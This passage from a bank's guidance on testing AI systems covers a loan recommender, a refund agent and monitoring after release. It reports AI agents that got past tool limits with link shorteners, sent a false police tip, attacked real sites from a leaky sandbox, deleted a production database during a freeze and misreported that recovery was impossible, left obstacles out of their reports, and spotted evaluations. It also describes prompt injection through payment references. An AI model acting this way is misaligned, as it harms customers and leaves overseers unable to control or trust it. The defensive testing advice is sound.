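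Testing should use newer cases than the ones the team used to build the system. For example, the team could develop the recommender on loans made up to the end of 2023 and test it on loans made in 2024. A random split would make the test easier, because economic conditions would be the same for both sets of loans. Even a split by date is imperfect with a language model, because the training data of a model trained in 2026 may include information about the interest rates and job losses of 2024.

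The best protection against this is a trial on new customers. For three months, lending staff could choose a loan for each customer before seeing the system's choice, then investigate every case where the two differ. The final outcome of a five-year loan won't be known for five years, but missed first payments, complaints and early requests to refinance should reveal some bad recommendations within months.

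### Comparison with a simpler model

The team should also build the simplest system that could do the job, such as a scorecard with ten inputs, and test it and the language model on the same cases. Suppose the two choose the same loan, or equally good ones, in 2,940 of 3,000 cases. In the other 60, reviewers prefer the language model's choice 34 times and the scorecard's 26 times.

That is little evidence that the language model is better, because a fair coin would land on heads at least 34 times in 60 tosses about 18% of the time. The scorecard always gives the same answer for the same case, and staff can explain each result by looking at the points, so the bank should choose the scorecard unless the language model offers a clear benefit. For example, the language model might be able to use a customer's written explanation that last year's missed payments followed an illness. The team should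 test that benefit on customers who give such explanations, because an average over all 3,000 cases could hide it.

### A fairness test

Suppose the recommender offers a loan to 60% of customers in group A and 51% in group B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives a ratio of 0.85. People often compare such ratios with 0.8, a rule of thumb from 1978 US employment guidelines for spotting hiring practices that may disadvantage a group. It isn't a general legal test, so a lender could still be discriminating unlawfully at 0.9 or might have a good explanation for a ratio of 0.7.

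The ratio is also only an estimate. With n customers in each group, the 95% interval for its logarithm is:

ln(0.85) ± 1.96 × √(0.40 / (0.60n) + 0.49 / (0.51n))

The first two rows of the table below show the results converted back from logarithms. The third row shows the result of the same method for groups of unequal size.

| Customers in group A | Customers in group B | 95% interval for the ratio |
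|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 0.75 to 0.96 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| 40,000 | 500 | 0.78 to 0.93 |

With 400 customers in each group, the whole interval is below 1, so the bank has reasonable evidence that the rates differ, but it can't rule out a ratio below 0.8. It can rule that out with 4,000 in each group, though about 1,700 would be enough if the observed ratio stayed at 0.85.

The case in the third row is harder to test. A group that makes up 1% of customers gets only 500 of the bank's 50,000 recommendations a year, and comparing it with a very large group does little to make up for the small sample. The bank can combine several years of data or create test cases that differ only in the customer's group. It shouldn't report finding no problem if its sample was too small to detect one.

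A difference in offer rates also has to be explained. Suppose the bank divides both groups by ability to repay.

| Ability to repay | Offer rate in both groups | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 80% | 60% | 42% |
| Lower | 30% | 40% | 58% |

These figures produce exactly the original rates of 60% and 51%, although the recommender treats customers in the same row alike. The whole difference comes from the shares. The bank still has to examine how it measured ability to repay. If the measure ignores income from a second job, and more people in group B have one, the measure is unfair and the table won't show it.

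Comparing only offer rates can miss other harms. Both groups might receive offers equally often while one gets more expensive loans. On a $10,000 loan over five years, an interest rate of 9.2% costs about $350 more than one of 8%. The ratio between groups also depends on whether the bank counts offers or refusals. If 98% of one group and 96% of another receive an offer, the offer rates look nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.98, but the second group is refused twice as often. The team should compare offers, refusals, prices and later arrears. It should choose the comparisons before it sees the results, because twenty separate comparisons at the 95% level would produce one false alarm on average even if the system were perfectly fair.

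To run these tests, the bank has to know who belongs to each group. It usually knows customers' ages, but European law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health or religion. The law has a narrow permission to use such data for detecting and correcting bias, which the 2026 amendment extends to deployers as well as providers, and to systems that aren't high-risk. Cooley notes that the use must still be strictly necessary, so the bank should first establish that less sensitive or artificial data wouldn't be enough.

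### Explaining one recommendation

A customer who asks why they didn't see the cheaper loan needs the reason that applied to them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible account of how the system used their data. A formula alone isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may help. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions that rely on high-risk systems.

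A language model can easily write a convincing explanation that doesn't give the real reason for a recommendation. Suppose it writes, "We did not offer you the cheaper loan because your existing repayments are too high." The testers can lower the repayments in a copy of the customer's record and run the case again. If the cheaper loan still doesn't appear, the explanation is false or incomplete. As with the other small tests, 59 explanations without a failure would suggest that fewer than about 5% are wrong in this way.

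This test works only if the bank can recreate the original recommendation. For each recommendation, the bank should save the customer data, the loans available that day, the versions of the model and its instructions, and the explanation the customer received. Saving the data also helps customers correct it, since many complaints may arise because the bank had the wrong income on file.

An appeal should go to someone who can change the result and who sees the customer's evidence before the system's reasoning. The bank can test the process with 20 invented appeals, half of which should succeed. If the reviewer upholds all 20 original recommendations, the appeal process isn't working.

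### Independent challenge

The internal reviewer that Tier 3 requires should examine the product team's choices before its results. If the team classed the system as marketing, the reviewer should try to prove that it judges creditworthiness. If the team tested the system on loans from 2024, the reviewer can test it on loans from 2022. The reviewer should also recalculate the fairness figures from the raw records, since a team can remove an awkward result by defining the groups slightly differently.

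The reviewer can do the same with the simpler model. A team that wants to release a language model has little reason to build a good scorecard, so it may compare its model with a weak one. Giving the reviewer two weeks to build a better scorecard is an easy way to find out. If the reviewer's version performs as well as the language model, the senior executive who approves the release should have to explain in writing why the bank needs the more complicated system.

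### Responsibility for what the system tells customers

The recommender also makes statements about the loans it offers, and the bank will probably be responsible for them. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. But Air Canada didn't allow claims after the journey, and it refused to pay.

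In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told people, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Its decisions don't bind other courts, but a bank elsewhere would be unwise to rely on the airline's argument.

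The tribunal held Air Canada liable even though the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. It saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another. So the bank can't count on a link to the full terms, or a line saying that AI can make mistakes, to protect it from a false statement about a fee. The tribunal also found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Careful test records would give a bank some evidence that it had taken such care.

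Preventing the false statement would be better still. If the recommender writes "You can repay this loan early at no cost" about a loan with an early repayment charge, and that loan accounts for one recommendation in ten, 5,000 customers a year could read it. Ordinary software, rather than the language model, can insert the interest rate, fees and repayment terms from the bank's approved product records, then block any offer in which the model has added a figure or a promise.

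## Testing an agent that can take actions

The refund agent changes bank accounts by itself, so its errors take effect before anyone sees them. A safeguard that depends on someone noticing errors therefore comes too late to prevent them.

The agent also works in steps that build on earlier ones. To settle a dispute, it might read the complaint, find the fee in the account history, look up the fee schedule, check for an earlier refund, pay, and write to the customer. If it picks the wrong fee in the account history, it can refund the wrong amount even if it does every other step correctly. Burugupalli and colleagues describe a similar failure in choosing hospitals for a drug trial. One component reads the trial's requirements correctly and another finds the right enrolment figures, but the hand-off between them omits each hospital's current capacity, so the ranking of hospitals is misleading.

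An agent can also reach the correct result through an improper step. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes a case in Australia where someone asked an AI agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checked only the user's booking would have missed the removal.

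### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose the agent takes 20 steps to settle a dispute and gets each one right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets through all 20 without a mistake in 82% of disputes:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The share of disputes the agent gets right doesn't depend much on whether its errors are independent, unless they are heavily concentrated in a few difficult disputes. In that case, the share could rise as high as 99%. If no dispute contained more than one error, it would fall only to 80%. An agent that noticed and repaired half its mistakes would get about 90% of disputes right. To get 99.9% right without repairs, it would need to get each step right 99.995% of the time.

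Even 99.9% leaves 1,000 wrong refunds in a million.

Published results for current models seldom measure reliability at this level. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models can complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, but at that length they succeed only half the time. This is impressive for software work, where a programmer can check the result and try again. The refund agent, however, has to get a ten-minute task right 999 times in 1,000. In the same month, the research group Epoch AI graded models by hand on tasks from its own work. Against the standard it expects of employees, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Handling disputed fees is simpler and more repetitive than research, so the agent should score higher, but the bank has to test it to find out how much higher.

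### What the agent could do and what it needs to do

Before running any tests, the team should list every action that the agent's tools and login allow, along with its worst effect. It can then remove the actions the agent doesn't need. For the refund agent, part of the list might look like this:

| Possible action | Worst effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the disputed account | Leaks one customer's history | Keep until the dispute closes |
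| Read any other account | Leaks many customers' histories | Remove |
| Refund a fee | Pays the wrong person or amount | Keep, up to $50 and only to the account that paid the fee |
| Make any other payment | Empties an account | Remove |
| Change a customer's contact details | Helps an impostor take over the account | Remove |
| Write to the customer | Makes a false promise | Keep, using approved wording |
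| Close a dispute | A customer loses money and nobody looks again | Keep, and let the customer reopen it |

The agent would harm customers who are owed a refund mostly by closing their disputes, but this action is easy to leave off the list because it looks like paperwork.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. The current agent framework from IMDA, Singapore's regulator (May 2026, updated in June), recommends least privilege, with limits enforced by software in preference to limits written in the agent's instructions. In one of its case studies, Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, runs its payroll with an agent. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources sets which records the agent may use and caps the amount it may transfer at total base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware then checks every action against these limits. The agent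 never receives salaries or bank details, only reference codes, so an attacker can't trick it into revealing them. Terminal 3 sells this kind of technology, and the case study includes no test results, but the bank could copy the design.

IMDA also recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to an accountable person or department. If the refund agent shares a clerk's login, nobody can tell from the records whether the clerk or the agent made a payment.

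Some actions should be off limits to the agent, however well it performs. At Dayos, the automation company that lets an agent reset passwords, the agent only diagnoses the problem in another 30% of IT requests, and an engineer must approve the fix. It doesn't handle the riskiest 10%, such as security changes. Similarly, the bank could let only its clerks handle disputes that involve a dead customer's account or an allegation of fraud.

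Engineers then need to try to get around the remaining limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that its Claude models used link shorteners to get past limits in their web-fetching tool. This trick could get past a rule that checks only the address the agent types and not the page it leads to.

### Testing whole trajectories

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's steps on a task, including what it read, which tools it called and what it changed. IMDA advises organisations to test the whole workflow, not just the final output. The tests should show whether the agent completes the task, follows the organisation's procedures, calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order, and copes with errors. In October 2026, IMDA added a starter kit for testing agents, developed with government agencies and more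 than 20 companies. Singapore is revising its rules again to allow for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026), so the bank should check for a newer version before designing its tests.

VITAL, whose scoring method the bank used to cross-check its tiers, divides an agent's behaviour into five areas for testing. The table gives an invented example of a test for each area.

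| Area | Test for the refund agent | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and planning | A customer disputes two fees, of which the bank charged one in error | It refunds both or neither |
| Tool use | A payment goes through, but the confirmation never arrives | It pays again |
| Retrieval | The library contains both last year's fee schedule and this year's | It applies the old fee |
| Coordination | Another agent passes on a false message that a manager has approved the refund | It pays without checking |
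| Interaction with people | A clerk presses "stop" after the agent has decided but before it pays | It pays anyway |

The tool-use tests should also check whether the agent tries to gain extra permissions or evade restrictions. Burugupalli and colleagues want to know about attempts even when a barrier stops them. A blocked attempt is still a warning, because the next barrier may be weaker.

Agents can fail to coordinate even when none of them is deceptive. IMDA gives the example of a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent that blocks refunds above a threshold. Each could pass its own tests, but the first would promise customers refunds that the second then blocks, so the bank has to test such agents together.

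Ordinary software can score much of this by comparing the bank's records before and after each test. A simple successful dispute should produce one credit of the right amount to the right account, one letter and one closed case. If anything else has changed, the agent has failed, even if the refund is correct. Software can also check that the agent opened the account history and looked for an earlier refund before it paid. The team shouldn't require an exact order of steps, because it usually doesn't matter whether the agent reads the fee schedule before or after the complaint.

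The agent's own account of what it did is weaker evidence than the tool log. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that the models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had blocked their work. OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding agent greatly reduced these omissions. The bank can test for the same problem by making the account history unavailable in some disputes. The agent should stop and report that it can't get the history. If it writes a confident explanation instead, the failed request will still be in the tool log.

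Written reasoning can still help the team find the cause of a failure. In a trial by Google and Singaporean government agencies, an agent filled in applications for social assistance, and testers gave it some personal details that the forms didn't need. In a significant number of cases, it included them. Its reasoning suggested that it sometimes thought the details were relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use everything it had received. Correcting these two mistakes requires different instructions.

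### Keeping the sandbox closed

A sandbox is a test environment that can't affect anything outside it. For the refund agent, this would be a copy of the payment system with fake money and old disputes with customers' names removed. It should be as slow and unreliable as the real system, because tests with only fast, error-free responses don't show whether the agent can handle a payment that times out. IMDA wants testing to mirror real use as closely as possible, but warns against giving an agent real tools too early just to make the tests realistic.

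Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder during a test on 18 July. The model's task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Its instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but didn't forbid sending a form, according to the company's account quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

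The tip ended up as spam. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". In other cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and it has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

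The company would probably have found the gap if it had listed the actions a browser can take. The instructions listed some things the model mustn't do, but submitting a form would have been near the top of a list of browser actions. The company could then have run the same tasks on saved copies of web pages, where testers would have seen the model filling in forms without anything reaching a real site.

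The logs also contained the tip from the first day, so an automatic daily search for submitted forms could have found it in July. A bank that records every trajectory but reads only those that end in a complaint would have the same weakness.

A sandbox meant to be isolated can still be connected to real systems. In an earlier set of incidents, evaluators told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Before the bank puts an agent in its sandbox, an engineer should run an ordinary script there that tries to reach an outside website, a live account and the real email server. Every attempt should fail. The engineer should repeat the check whenever anyone changes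 the sandbox.

### Running the same dispute again

An agent can settle a dispute correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. If it gets a particular dispute right 90% of the time, and the runs are independent, it will get that dispute right eight times in a row only 43% of the time:

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

An average success rate doesn't show how consistent an agent is. One agent might have a 90% chance of getting each dispute right, while another always gets 90% of disputes right and always gets the rest wrong. Both score about 90% on a single round of tests. But if the bank runs each dispute eight times, the first agent gets it right every time in only about 43% of disputes, compared with 90% for the second. The second agent is much easier to make safe, because the team can find out what its failures have in common and send disputes of that kind to a clerk.

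The bank could run 50 disputes eight times each and report the share of disputes with no failures. The 400 runs don't count as 400 independent cases when estimating the error rate, since they cover only 50 disputes. Some runs should include small changes that shouldn't matter, such as a spelling mistake or a different date format, as IMDA also recommends. If the answer changes with the spelling, two customers with the same complaint may get different refunds.

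If the agent is inconsistent, customers can also resubmit a bad claim until it is accepted. If the agent accepts a bad claim 10% of the time, a customer who submits it eight times has a 57% chance of getting paid at least once. A rule that sends any second complaint about the same fee to a clerk would prevent this, and engineers can test the rule without running the model.

### Hostile inputs

An attacker can hide an instruction in a complaint or in any other text the agent reads from outsiders. For example, anyone who sends a customer one cent can write the payment reference that appears in the account history. Testers should plant instructions in complaints, attachments, payment references and merchants' names.

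Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 attacks on 30 agents that use tools. An agent built on GPT-4 followed the planted instruction in about a quarter of cases, and more often when the attacker reinforced it. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models probably follow such instructions less often. But an attacker can keep trying, because sending a thousand complaints costs almost nothing. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63%.

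Even if the agent resists nearly all the planted instructions, the tests should include runs in which an attack succeeds, to confirm that the agent still can't send money to another account or send more than the limit. If no attack succeeds, engineers can replace the model with a script that makes the worst possible requests.

Some attackers won't need hidden instructions. A customer can lie convincingly, or split a $300 claim into six claims of $50 to stay below the amount at which a clerk gets involved. Staff who investigate fraud would be good testers because they know what customers try. Burugupalli and colleagues also recommend tests with malformed inputs and with source data that is missing or inconsistent, since these can cause the same harm as an attack even when there is no attacker.

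### When a person's approval counts as evidence

The bank sends refunds above $50 to a clerk, but data from coding agents suggest caution in treating the clerk's approval as evidence that those refunds are safe. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. In February, it had reported that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead, which a clerk can't do with thousands of refunds a day.

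A high approval rate doesn't show whether people are reviewing requests carefully. If 93% of requests were sensible, an attentive user would approve 93% of all requests. A clerk who approves 97% of refund requests might have rejected every bad one, or might have approved every bad one and rejected some good ones at random.

To tell them apart, the bank can plant bad requests among the real ones. If clerks approve about 50,000 refunds a year, 59 planted requests in a month would be about 1.4% of what they see, too few to put them on alert. The payment system should recognise the planted requests and discard any that a clerk approves. If the clerks stop all 59, they probably miss fewer than about 5% of errors like these. If they stop only 40, the bank should assume that about a third of such errors get past them.

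The result also depends on what the clerks can see. Burugupalli and colleagues point out that a reviewer at the end of a task may reject an implausible result but can't detect an earlier omission if the screen doesn't show it. A reviewer who approves a plan at the beginning has little control over what the agent does later. IMDA wants approval requests to be short and easy to digest, without long logs. This conflicts with showing reviewers enough to catch omissions, but a good screen can largely do both by showing the disputed fee, the relevant rule and any earlier refund. Ordinary software can take these directly from the bank's records. If the agent writes the summary instead and has misread the account, the summary will be short and clear but wrong.

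The payment system should pay exactly what the clerk approved. Engineers can test this by changing the amount or the account after approval, which should cause the payment to fail. If no clerk answers, or the approval system breaks down, the agent shouldn't pay.

Approval therefore counts as evidence of safety once the bank has measured how many bad requests clerks stop with the screen and workload they will have in practice. Asking for approval less often may help. Singapore's government technology agency found that coding assistants constantly asked developers for approval, so it let some commands run in a sandbox without asking. The bank could similarly let the agent look things up without approval, so that clerks can concentrate on payments.

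### Stopping and undoing

The team should also test the stop button. At a million refund actions a year, an agent makes about 114 an hour. If it takes 15 minutes to reach the right person and halt the agent, about 30 more refunds will go out, worth at most $1,500 with a limit of $50 each, though an agent that has gone wrong may work much faster than usual. The team should stop the agent at different points in a task, including just before a payment, and count what still goes through. It should also check whether a second copy of the agent picks up the unfinished work.

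For the undo test, staff can try to reverse 100 refunds in the sandbox and compare each account with its original state. Reversing the payment may not undo all the effects of a refund. The customer may already have received a letter confirming it, and if the reversal pushes them into overdraft, the bank may charge a new fee.

An incident with Replit's AI coding agent shows why these tests should come before release. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no further changes without permission. It deleted the application's production, or live, database, which contained records on more than 1,200 executives. It then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development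 databases from production ones.

The agent had only been instructed not to make changes, and it still had the access to make them. A list of its possible actions would have included "delete the production database". A tester could then have used a copy of the database to give the agent a task it might try to complete by making changes during a freeze. A practice restoration would have shown that the rollback worked, so nobody would have had to rely on the agent to tell them during an emergency.

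### Agents that recognise a test

Relying on any of the sandbox results means assuming that the agent will behave the same way at work, which has become harder to do. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated, according to OpenAI's system card, as quoted in a November 2026 review by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This is another reason to score an agent on what it changed as well as what it wrote.

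The error-rate calculation assumes that test cases resemble real use, and a case that the agent recognises as a test may not. Suppose the refund agent recognises 60% of its 2,995 test cases and takes enough extra care with them to avoid any serious errors. Only the other 1,198 cases measure its normal behaviour. If it passes them all, the upper bound on its normal error rate is about 0.25%, not 0.1%. If it recognises every case, the bank has learned almost nothing about its normal error rate, and adding more cases of the same kind won't help.

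Recognising a test could also make an agent behave worse, because it may think that nothing it does is real. This may partly explain Claude's attacks on real companies, since the evaluators had told it that it was in a simulation, but a later test suggests that it was not the whole problem. Anthropic edited a transcript of one of these incidents to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. One edited transcript is limited evidence.

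The bank could use the same method by writing each of 200 disputes in two versions. One would come from "Test Customer 1" with a balance of exactly $1,000. The other would have a realistic name, an untidy account history and a complaint full of irrelevant detail. If the agent is more careful with the obvious test, the sandbox results probably overstate how careful it will be with real customers. Treating both versions alike would be mildly reassuring, though the agent may have recognised both as tests.

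A refund agent probably has less reason than a model in a hacking exercise to behave differently in a test, but the bank can't rule this out with sandbox tests alone. It needs some evidence from real disputes, collected in a way that limits the harm from any mistakes.

### Releasing the agent in stages

IMDA recommends releasing agents gradually, for example by limiting who can use them, which tools they have or which systems they can reach. Singapore's government technology agency first released its coding assistants in October 2025 to its own developers, who used them only on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It built central logging and tested its safeguards before it began to extend access to other agencies.

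For the refund agent, the most useful things to limit are the number of disputes and the amount of money. The bank's payment system already refuses any refund above $50 and stops the agent at $80,000 a day. During the early stages, the daily cap can be much lower. The largest possible loss is the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before someone checks the refunds and stops the agent:

largest loss = daily cap × days between checks

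The table applies this to an illustrative release.

| Stage | What the agent does | Daily cap | Longest time between checks | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Settles old disputes with invented money | $0 | None needed | $0 |
| Shadow | Records what it would do about new disputes, while clerks decide and pay | $0 | None needed | $0 |
| Small trial | Settles 1% of disputes | $800 | 30 days | $24,000 |
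| Larger trial | Settles 10% of disputes | $8,000 | 7 days | $56,000 |
| Full release | Settles all disputes it is allowed to handle | $80,000 | 1 day | $80,000 |

The agent does a hundred times as much work at full release as in the small trial, but the largest possible loss only a little more than triples, because the bank checks more often. If the bank still checked once a month at full release, it could lose $2.4 million.

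In the shadow stage, the agent reads today's complaints, which contain fewer clues that it is being tested. As in the loan recommender's trial, staff decide first. When a clerk and the agent disagree, a senior colleague can judge which decision was right without knowing who made each one. Some of the agent's apparent errors will turn out to be clerks' mistakes.

The small trial produces about 820 settled disputes in 30 days, and reviewers can check them all in about 137 hours. If they find no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate is about 0.37%. This is weaker than the 0.1% bound from the sandbox, but it comes from cases involving real customers and real money. In the larger trial, the agent settles 2,995 disputes in about 11 days. If reviewers find no serious errors in those either, the bank will have evidence from live use for the 0.1% bound.

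The bank still won't know that the true rate is below its original limit of ten errors in a million, since showing that directly would take about 300,000 clean cases. It also won't have ruled out a successful attack. Suppose an attacker discovers a wording that always works and submits a claim for $50 every ten seconds. Without a daily cap, the attacker could take $432,000 in a day. The cap limits the day's loss to $80,000 at full release and $800 during the small trial, even if the bank didn't predict the wording.

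An attacker could use up a single daily cap early in the day, and honest customers would then have to wait until the next day. A separate limit for each customer, such as $100 a month, would make this much harder, because the attacker would need hundreds of accounts. The bank should also decide what happens to disputes that arrive after the agent stops. Sending them all to the clerks would give them more cases than they could read properly.

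Before each stage, the team should write down what would let the agent move forward and what would send it back. For example, it might move from the small trial to the larger one if reviewers find no serious error, every limit has held and the clerks have blocked the planted requests. Even a $3 payment to the wrong account should send it back to the sandbox, because the payment system should have made that impossible.

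The caps don't protect customers whose refunds the agent wrongly refuses, so at each stage that involves real customers, reviewers should read a random sample of refused disputes as well as paid ones. During the small trial they can read every refusal. In the larger trial and after full release, a sample of 299 refusals without a serious error would support a limit of 1% on wrongful refusals, though the bank may well decide its customers deserve a stricter limit.

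## Keeping tiers correct after release

A tier applies to a feature as described in its context-of-use statement. After release, the vendor updates the model, staff find new uses for the output, and IT connects the feature to another system. Within a few months, the statement may no longer match the feature.

### Re-tiering triggers

A re-tiering trigger is a change or event that obliges the organisation to assess a feature's tier again. The bank could use six.

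| Trigger | Example | How the bank would find out |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The vendor replaces the model behind the summariser | The contract requires notice, and a script checks the version every day |
| New tool | The staff assistant can now send emails | IT grants no permission without checking the feature's statement |
| New data source | The loan recommender starts to read card transactions | The data's owner has to approve the connection |
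| New audience | Contractors start to use the staff assistant | Someone compares the user list with the statement every month |
| New downstream use | A team pastes summaries into complaint files | Someone asks users every quarter what they do with the output |
| Incident | The refund agent tries to pay the wrong account | Error reports, complaints and the log of blocked payments |

A trigger doesn't always change the tier. A new model version makes the old test results out of date, but it usually doesn't change the tier, which depends on the harm an error could cause. A new audience may make the tier too low even if the test results are still sound.

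The Government of Canada has a similar list for automated decisions. A department must treat an existing system as new if it upgrades the system's analytical capabilities, changes which clients the system affects, or uses it for another service. The list exempts routine maintenance, security patches, moving the system unchanged to another host, and retraining that doesn't significantly affect how the system works. The retraining exemption is risky for a language model, because nobody knows whether an update is significant until they have tested it. The bank should rerun its tests after every model update, however minor the vendor says it is.

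Some changes are too gradual to set off any trigger, so the bank also needs scheduled reviews, perhaps once a year for Tiers 1 and 2 and every quarter for Tiers 3 and 4. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff override a system, then use these records to correct problems. A rise in overrides can reveal a problem before customers notice it. If clerks used to reject 4% of the refund agent's requests and now reject 9%, the bank should find out why.

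### A summariser that opens complaint tickets

Suppose the summariser passed its test on 773 meetings and the bank released it to all staff. Later, for convenience, the office-technology team makes it open a ticket in the complaints system whenever a meeting discusses a customer's complaint. The ticket includes the customer's name, the problem and any decision from the meeting. The model and the summaries stay the same.

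The summariser's statement prohibits using it for customer files or as input to another system, so the tickets are a new feature. The change also sets off three triggers because it adds a tool, an audience (the complaints handlers) and a downstream use.

Two assessors then go through the five tiering questions. They find that the complaints system passes small fee disputes to the refund agent, so a wrong ticket could trigger a refund that no one decided to make. The tickets therefore belong in Tier 4 with the agent.

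The team can avoid this by sending the tickets to a queue that the agent's login can't open, where a complaints handler reads each one and decides what to do. A wrong ticket could still mislead the handler, but the bank could correct the mistake, so this is a Tier 2 feature. The table shows what happens to the original evidence under this design.

| Original evidence | Does it hold for the tickets? | What the team must add |
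|---|---|---|
| Context-of-use statement | No, it prohibits this use | A new statement and tier |
| 773 graded summaries | Only as evidence about summaries that attendees read | Tests of the tickets themselves |
| Error guide | Partly | New serious errors: the wrong customer, a false complaint, a missing ticket |
| Tests that it won't open other people's meetings | Yes | A check that tickets don't reveal confidential discussions to handlers |
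| Transcript with a planted instruction | No, the summariser had no ticket tool when the team ran this test | Planted instructions to open false tickets |
| Readers who attended the meeting | No, handlers weren't there | A test of how many wrong tickets handlers catch |
| Button for reporting errors | Only for attendees | A way for handlers and customers to report errors |
| Off switch | Partly | A way to find and withdraw tickets it has already opened |

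The 773 summaries are weak evidence because few of them concern complaints. If 5% of meetings discuss a complaint, the sample contains about 39 such meetings. Even if the summariser made no serious errors in those 39, the 95% upper bound on its serious error rate for complaint meetings would be about 7.4%. The bank holds about 12,000 complaint meetings a year, so nearly 900 tickets a year could be wrong.

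A missing ticket also matters more than a missing line in a summary. Employees used to open these tickets by hand, but they will stop once they expect the software to do it, and a complaint that the software misses may then reach nobody.

The summariser could also open false tickets. The other 228,000 meetings a year contain no complaint. If it opened a ticket after 1% of them, handlers would receive 2,280 false tickets a year, about one in six of all the tickets they see.

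The team therefore needs two tests. To check that serious errors occur in no more than 0.5% of meetings with a complaint, it needs 598 such meetings without a serious error. It can find these meetings through the tickets employees opened by hand, though this will miss any complaints they forgot to log. To test for false tickets, it can run the summariser on 3,000 random past meetings and read the 150 or so tickets it opens. If none is false, the summariser probably opens false tickets in no more than about 0.1% of meetings. At ten minutes per case, the two tests would take about 125 hours.

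### How monitoring effort affects detection

Once a feature is in use, the bank can estimate its error rate by having people review a random sample of outputs. The number of reviews depends on how small a change the bank wants to detect. If p₀ is the accepted error rate and p₁ is the higher rate it wants to detect, it needs roughly:

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the higher rate. The bank needs about 800 reviewed summaries to tell a rate of 2% from the summariser's accepted 1%. The table shows how long that takes and how many serious errors above the accepted number the summariser would make in the meantime.

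| Summaries reviewed per week | Reviewers' time per week | Weeks to reach 800 | Extra serious errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 67 hours | 2 | About 90 |
| 100 | 17 hours | 8 | About 370 |
| 20 | 3 hours | 40 | About 1,850 |

Reviewing 20 a week takes little effort, but the bank might not discover until autumn that an update in January doubled the error rate. Larger changes show up sooner. By the same formula, detecting a jump to 5% takes about 75 reviews, less than a week's work at 100 a week.

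The bank could investigate whenever reviewers find 13 or more serious errors in 800 summaries. A summariser with a true error rate of 2% would reach that number about 81% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% about 6% of the time. If the rate is 1% and the bank repeats the check every eight weeks, it has about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The owner can therefore decide whether to switch the summariser off during an investigation. Errors that users report should stay out of this count, because adding them to a random sample would make the rate look higher than it is.

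Sampling is much less useful for rare errors. People would have to review about 8,000 refunds, which would take over 1,300 hours, to notice that the refund agent's serious error rate had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%. The bank is better off relying on payment limits and automatic checks of every refund, and having people review a smaller sample for errors that software can't recognise.

### Continuous assurance

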